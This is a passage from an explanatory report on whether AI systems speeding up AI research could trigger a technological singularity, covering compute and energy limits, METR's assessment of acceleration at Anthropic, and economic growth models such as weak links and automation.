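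METR also asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. This fits the view that agents quickly find the improvements they are capable of finding, after which further searching yields almost nothing. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and a better model might find more improvements before its progress stalls.

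If AI improves only some parts of the work, the other parts soon limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models faster to run, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. This is one reason they expect growth to come in spurts, each of which ends unless AI also learns to do the harder part.

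The need for human judgement is an obstacle today, but it is unlikely to be a permanent one. People learn judgement from the results of past experiments, and an AI laboratory would produce many more of those results than any person could read. The laboratories' own records are the best evidence of how much the judgement of AI systems has already improved.

### How long can computing power keep growing?

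The worry about fixed computing power may seem premature, because the supply is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 150,000 in ten years.

That can't last long unless the economy also grows much faster. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that AI computing takes 0.5 per cent of world economic output and that a dollar buys 40 per cent more computing power each year. Spending would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, and would equal today's entire world output in just over six years. Starting at 0.1 per cent would add only about two years.

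Electricity sets a similar limit. If AI began with 0.5 per cent of the world's supply and its use doubled every year, AI would need the entire supply in under eight years. More efficient chips and new power stations would delay this, but power stations take years to build.

Local opposition may slow the growth of computing power sooner. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues report. Growth could also slow if investors lose patience, since the laboratories pay for much of their expansion with outside money instead of revenue.

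Growth in computing power could slow without stopping. If spending on AI computing levelled off as a share of the economy, the economy grew by 3 per cent a year and chips kept improving by 40 per cent a year, computing power would still double in under two years. Over thirty years it would grow more than 50,000-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI. They assume that computing power, not labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They then show that the growth rate of METR's time horizon should be proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon should too.

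They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the results well across about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. For AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. The most demanding milestones are delayed longest because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

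The exact dates are already outdated because the calculation assumes the horizon doubles every seven months, and recent doublings have been faster. The more serious limitation is that Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge they assume from the start that a software-only explosion can't happen. They show what happens if computing power is the bottleneck, but not whether it is. Historical trends can't settle this because computing power and research staff both grew quickly in the same years.

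Their forecast is still useful as a cautious case. Even without help from AI labour, a slowdown delays these milestones by years, which would leave most of a thirty-year period.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Physics sets one limit on the efficiency of chips, because erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A leading AI chip of 2023 used roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. If an operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip used about 200,000 times the minimum energy.

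The thousand is only a guess, and today's kind of transistor will probably stop improving well before it reaches the limit. But a computer that avoids erasing information could in principle go beyond it. A 200,000-fold improvement is between 17 and 18 doublings, which would take about 35 years at one doubling every two years.

Davidson and Houlden's comparison with the human brain suggests that software could become about 10,000 times more efficient. That would take about 13 doublings, or nearly nine years at the recent pace of one every eight months. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and evolution may not have found the most efficient way to learn, so the true limit could be considerably nearer or further away.

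These ceilings limit how much progress is possible, not how fast it happens. If AI made research ten times faster, nine years of software gains would take about eleven months. Thirty-five years of chip improvements would take three and a half years, but only if companies could also rebuild their factories ten times faster.

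## How strong is the loop in AI laboratories now?

AI already speeds up research in at least one leading laboratory, though by far less than tenfold. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it is the company's own account. The easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are the least informative about how much each new model speeds up work on the next one.

### How much of the work does AI do?

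Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet says AI generates half of Google's new code. Each company reports its own figure and decides what counts as AI-written.

Even an accurate measure of how much code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. If an engineer let Claude write all the code but spent all the time saved checking it, AI's share would be 100 per cent and the work would go no faster.

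Output per person is a slightly better measure of the loop's strength. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code would affect research. In all the economic models he used, a researcher's total output more than doubled. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

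A simple example shows the dependence on that assumption. Suppose coding has a weight of one-third in research output and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of that code is padding, useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by about 60 per cent.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led, and people still supervise this work. A year earlier, the company had surveyed 132 of its engineers, who could completely hand over up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mostly the tedious ones, according to Shibu (2025) in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

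OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. That is reasonable, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to run experiments, but the growth doesn't measure how much the models contributed to research.

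The best of these internal figures comes from Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that AI will remain unable to match human research judgement. But each comparison covers one decision, and a research project depends on a long series of them, many made before the results of earlier ones are clear.

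### How much faster do people work?

The cleanest way to measure how much AI tools speed up work is to assign them to people at random. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a similar experiment with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether AI was allowed. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them faster, and even afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about a fifth.

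The finding of a slowdown is now out of date, because the tools have improved greatly. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more, since most later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. A new trial would be hard to run inside a leading laboratory, because half of the work would have to be done without the tools that now write most of the code.

METR (2026) instead surveyed technical workers, and the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Looking back to March 2025, around when the programmers in the trial were slower with AI, respondents estimated that they produced 1.3 times as much value with it.

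Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In a survey reported with Mythos Preview in April 2026, they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12, double what staff had said about the earlier Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

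These numbers come from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. An engineer who finishes a week's coding in a morning may still wait days for access to chips. METR (2026) found similar faults in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have affected the answers.

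The rise from one survey to the next is probably more informative than any single answer, because the trend is still real if people exaggerate by roughly the same factor each time. But working at a company whose leaders constantly talk about AI speeding up research could make people exaggerate more over time.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

If an AI system could do a whole research project on its own, there would be no need to ask people how much it helped them. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this, using two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original authors rejected both write-ups. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents failed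 at the part of research that is hardest to check automatically, as earlier tests of autonomous research suggested they would.

Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn about a similar division of labour, in which AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarises METR's view as saying that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

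### Two scales for measuring progress

Determining whether research is speeding up requires a measure of how fast the models improve. Researchers most often use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR first times human experts on a large set of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original set included 66 software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

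A success rate of 50 per cent is a low standard for most work. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The much lower estimate suggests that the model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

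The scale is also running out of tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and several models stronger than those it had tested have since come out. A future model might even have an infinite time horizon. That would be a mathematical singularity on this scale, but the change in the model could be small. A system that succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks, however long they were, would have an infinite horizon because its success rate would never fall to 50 per cent, even though it would still fail 40 per cent of the time.

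An unlimited time horizon would show that length was no longer the main obstacle on tasks like METR's. That would be a major achievement, because an AI system that can work for months without losing track of its goal could take over large parts of a research project. But METR's tasks have clear goals, and for most of them a computer can check whether the system has succeeded. The horizon would therefore be weak evidence of whether the system could choose a good research question or recognise a failing project. It also wouldn't show that progress was accelerating, since it doesn't measure how much computing power the system used or how much the system helped to build its successor.

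The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. It can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index is less likely than a single benchmark to become too easy. But most of the tests are still easy to grade, and a point on the index has no natural meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

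Across the models that Epoch AI has studied, the index typically rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or 15 points when it grows tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues use this relationship to estimate the strength of the whole loop.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Their calculation multiplies three numbers. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1:

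return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is r from Jones's equation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. They set the third number at 6.5, the slope behind the figures for computing power above. Nobody has measured the second number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

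To see why, suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point increases research effort by 15 per cent, effort rises by about 1 per cent, just enough to raise efficiency by another 1 per cent. If each point adds less than that, each round of gains is smaller than the one before.

They then estimate the present value from Anthropic's staff survey. In early 2025 there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster, so they start from no gain. If AI had made staff four times as productive by the time the index had risen 16 points, the gain per point was ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent. This is below the threshold, which would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

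Every number in this calculation involves a substantial assumption. The survey answer was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the two match only approximately. The fourfold gain is for staff, who are only one part of research effort. If labour and computing power each counted for half, a fourfold gain for staff would only double research effort, which comes to about 4 per cent per point. If the staff were exaggerating, as Cunningham's group thinks very likely, the true value is lower still.

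The slope of 6.5 comes from changes in training compute. Using it for algorithmic efficiency assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. There is some reason to doubt this, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

The return to research affects the threshold most. Cunningham's group lists several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the table shows the threshold for each one, assuming research inputs still triple every year.

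| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of training | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

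With the highest estimate, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already meet the threshold. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise in spending on coding models suggests that research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

A more basic limitation is that the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on how much the next point will add. Cunningham and colleagues expect that amount to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A doubling of research effort between two models meets the 15 per cent threshold if the newer one is less than 4.5 points ahead. In the October polls, Anthropic's staff reported a doubling between Mythos 5 and its successor, but this was in their own productivity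 rather than total research effort, and the polls deserve little trust.

Two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much greater, and claims the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. In the economists' model, a loop that weak would mean AI had raised research effort by only 30 to 60 per cent over the 16 points. That would have been a defensible reading of the evidence in spring 2026, but it is harder to reconcile with what METR reported in November.

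### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its models for the work, but did not pay it. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

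The blogger thezvi quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most important public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8).

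This is much better evidence than a staff survey because it measures the models rather than people's impressions. It also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5, rose to 1.9 once METR added newer internal models.

The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each one helped build the next, the rounds of the software loop have become very short, but the three may have been parallel projects.

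Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different reasonable choices of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

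METR lists other reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The index also mainly covers tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates have gone up again recently, and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world usefulness.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

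METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the acceleration other than AI. Its researchers guess that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but they think other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to what Anthropic said publicly in August, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September,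 found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, though it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The difference between "nearly two" and "about two" is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

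A doubling of overall progress may also mean that software progress more than doubled. Davidson and Houlden assumed for their simulation that better software and more training compute had each supplied half of earlier progress. On that assumption, if the contribution from compute continued at its old rate, software progress had to become three times as fast to double the total. The lowest speed-up they assumed from fully automated research was twofold. Anthropic may therefore have passed the bottom of their range while people still direct most of the work, although some of the extra software progress may not be due to AI.

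### What nobody outside can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

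His reason is sensible, but outsiders cannot examine the 80 per cent estimate, which is the figure that matters most for the loop. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and could gain from appearing to speed up, but its public estimate in August was lower than METR's in November, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were trying to exaggerate.

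The assessment is good evidence that the loop exists and has become strong enough to noticeably affect the pace of progress. It does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing over the year, though no faster than before. One doubling is also too little evidence to tell whether the acceleration is lasting or temporary.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during those 11 weeks, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. A similar assessment in a year would be more informative than the first. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.8 times its old level and the figure is still 1.8 next autumn, the speedup will have been large but one-off. If the figure has reached 3 or 4 without a matching increase in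 chips or staff, the case for self-sustaining acceleration will be much stronger.

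## Would faster AI research transform the rest of technology and the economy within decades?

A technological singularity concerns technology as a whole, of which AI software is only one part. A laboratory can improve an algorithm overnight, but a new battery needs raw materials and a factory, and a new drug needs trials on patients. Both also have little effect until people use them. So even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, medicine, energy and transport could still advance at their old pace.

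US income per person gives a rough scale for judging the wider effect. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. At that rate, income rises about sevenfold in a century. To fit the same rise into ten years, it would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year. (Income misses some benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI research might add decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than extra output.)

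### Narrow and broad capabilities

The software loop needs only the capabilities that help find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities are those that raise economic output. A model that gets much better at making code run faster strengthens the loop even if it is no more useful to a hospital than before.

Progress in broad capabilities can slow even while narrow capabilities accelerate. As a made-up example, suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself. Suppose also that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens its link to broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Under the economists' condition, broad capabilities accelerate only if the two effects add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so broad capabilities keep improving, but at a falling rate.

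The link between faster AI research and progress elsewhere might weaken because an AI system can practise optimisation on problems that a computer grades, while useful data on other kinds of work runs short. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. But they also describe how a narrow acceleration could spread if an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A system using that algorithm could perhaps learn a new job much as a trainee does.

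AI's measured effect on output is still small. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies a slight fall in employment. But output figures leave out some of AI's value. In online experiments, the amounts people wanted to be paid to give up chatbots implied benefits well above what AI companies earn from chatbots.

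### Drugs, crystals and the steps that take time

AI could raise productivity growth for a while without raising it in the long run. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, and afterwards output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it improved research. Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, likewise argues that speeding up research may be AI's most important economic effect.

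Drug development shows how hard it can be to speed up a whole field. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to get through trials and approval. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall only from twelve years to eight. AI could help more by better predicting which drugs will work. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so if AI chose candidates well enough for half to succeed, the same number entering trials would produce five times as many approved drugs.

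Early results suggest that AI has solved only part of this problem. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. AI seems to be good at designing safe molecules, but predicting which ones will treat a disease is harder.

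Some of the delay in clinical trials is avoidable. In 2020, companies took less than a year to get from the genome of the new coronavirus to an approved vaccine, partly by overlapping the phases of their trials. The virus was also spreading so fast that they didn't have to wait long to see who caught it. But a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later would have to run for about that long, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

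In materials science, researchers have already predicted far more materials than they have made. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about 0.2 per cent. A crystal made in a laboratory may still be useless or too expensive to manufacture.

### When half the tasks become free

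Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks that hold back everything else. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. It would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect. In the same way, computers can now do certain calculations at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which ones to do.

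Suppose 100 workers each do a different one of 100 tasks, and every unit of output needs all 100. AI then does 50 of the tasks without any workers. If nobody changes jobs, output doesn't rise, because the other 50 tasks go on at their old pace. If the 50 displaced workers move to those tasks, each one has two workers and output doubles. Output can't rise further, however good AI becomes at its half of the work.

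This example assumes that firms need the tasks in fixed proportions. If they can partly make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, the gain is larger. When a share s of the tasks becomes free and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows this factor when s is one-half.

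| σ | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs. In this simple formula, output rises by 19 per cent when σ is 0.2 and no displaced workers change jobs. With the same σ, output would more than double if they all did. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how soon displaced workers find other useful work. For smaller changes, the gain is modest whether or not workers move. Software, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by only a few per cent at most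 when σ is 0.5.

Weak links also delay most of the gains until nearly all tasks are automated. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating the first 50 per cent doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent. A sevenfold rise would require machines to take over about 86 per cent of the tasks, and a singularity as defined here would require this within ten years. Jones warns that harm may come sooner than these gains, because breaking a single link can do a lot of damage.

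### Growth with a few tasks left

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built these ideas into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation by textile looms, steam engines and computers. If firms automate a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate. Automated goods become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the remaining tasks matter more. In farming, the classic case, machines made food abundant, and most of the economy now consists of other things.

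If machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, although output remains finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity in a finite time. In some versions of the model, growth explodes before automation is complete, but only when tasks substitute for one another easily enough.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs of an approaching explosion in economic growth. In his model, growth explodes if information can readily replace other inputs. Productivity growth should then speed up, for example, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Five of his seven tests were negative. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income and information equipment's share of capital were rising, but extending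 those trends put the explosion no earlier than about 2100.

In slides from February 2026, Jones reports that information technology has earned only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of value added since 1985, although computing has become vastly cheaper. If information technology easily replaced other inputs, its share should have grown much larger. However, tests like this would give little warning of faster growth, because when weak links limit output, automation has its largest effects only after machines have taken over most of the work.

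Charles Jones has since worked on a version in which the pace of automation is not fixed in advance. Jones and Tonetti (2026) begin *Past Automation and Future A.I* by estimating how much automation contributed to past growth. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

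In their simulations of the future, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least fifty years. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, simulated income becomes infinite around 2060.

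These results are preliminary, and one important input is weakly supported. Nobody has a complete record of when firms automated which tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

Their fastest case may also be too slow. In that case, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The benchmark of 22 per cent lies between the two. His objection has some force, since people did most of the work of automating the computer industry and AI might do it faster. But the computer industry is one of the easiest to automate, and it seems generous to assume that construction and nursing will follow the same path.

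Economists who study the next ten years expect far less than a transformation. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by under 0.1 percentage points, and Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7. Over a decade, those gains would make the economy about 1 and 7 per cent more productive, respectively.

### Machines that pay for more machines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the opposite case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They ask whether economic growth could become about ten times faster, as it did around the industrial revolution, if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

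Their main argument starts from a standard result in growth theory. An economy with twice as many workers and twice as many machines produces about twice as much, and more than twice as much if it also has better ideas. Higher output no longer leads to more workers. If AI and robots restored that link, the economy could build more of both inputs, and each doubling would make the next one easier.

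Suppose, for example, that a robot and the AI that runs it cost $100,000 and earn $50,000 a year after repairs and energy. If the owners spend half of that on new robots, the number of robots grows by 25 per cent a year. If better technology then halves the price, the same spending increases the number by 50 per cent a year. Growth this fast would exceed the 22 per cent benchmark even if the robots became no more intelligent.

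The earnings would be hard to sustain. With a thousand times as many robots, land and minerals would become scarce, and each robot might earn much less. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for scarce raw materials in the past, though they accept that supplies eventually run out. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it applies only once AI can replace human labour across the economy.

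Automating research is a less certain way to raise growth dramatically than automating production. In their review of the field, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the transition to faster growth but might not cause it alone.

### Loops that are too weak alone

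Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can do so together, and the most promising combination is software research with chip research. Davidson and colleagues started with the historical returns for chip technology, about 5, and adjusted the figure using rough guesses. They reduced it to 3, assuming that human thinking supplies about 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. They then doubled it because better chips also allow more capable models, and cut it to about 4 because the easy improvements run out.

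*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the research sectors of an economy as a network in which progress in one can speed up progress in the others. Adding up the sectors' returns leaves out which technologies help which.

A small version of such a network shows how this works. Suppose 1 per cent better software makes software improve 0.7 per cent faster and chips 0.4 per cent faster, and better chips have the same effects in reverse. Each loop alone has a strength of 0.7 and fades. But if software and chips both get 1 per cent better, each then improves 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent faster, so together they accelerate. The help has to go both ways. If better chips speed up software research but better software does nothing for chips, the combined strength is still only 0.7. (Mathematically, the combined strength is the largest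 eigenvalue of a table listing every effect of one sector on another.)

Higher output also creates feedback loops by funding AI development. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for AI progress to accelerate as a sum of three parts: the core software loop, the extra training compute and data this funding buys, and the extra computing power it buys for research. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2, the total is 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

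Nobody knows the real values, and Cunningham and colleagues list five more elasticities that would need to be estimated. AI's effect on national output is still hard to detect. It is easier to see in AI companies' revenue, which has roughly tripled each year, though most of what these companies spend still comes from investors.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

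That result conflicts less with Jones and Tonetti's date of 2060 than it seems to, because the six years begin only once AI has fully automated software research. Jones and Tonetti's model starts from the present economy and includes the time needed to automate it. In both models, the outcome also depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

Six years is probably too short even if the rest of the model is right. If each round of building chip factories takes about four years, only one full round would fit. The model gives good reason to believe that weak loops can combine, but little reason to expect this within six years.

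### Why people and firms take longer

In most of the models above, firms adopt a better technology as soon as it is cheaper. Electricity shows why this is optimistic. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to factory owners who at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

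The next table compares several slow processes with three-month training runs. The forty-year figure is a typical working life. If workers' ages are spread evenly, a quarter retire every ten years.

| Process | Time | Training runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A retraining course | 2 years | 8 |
| Trials and approval of a drug | 8 years | 32 |
| A quarter of workers retire | 10 years | 40 |
| All present workers retire | 40 years | 160 |
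| Electricity transforms factories and cities | 50 years | 200 |

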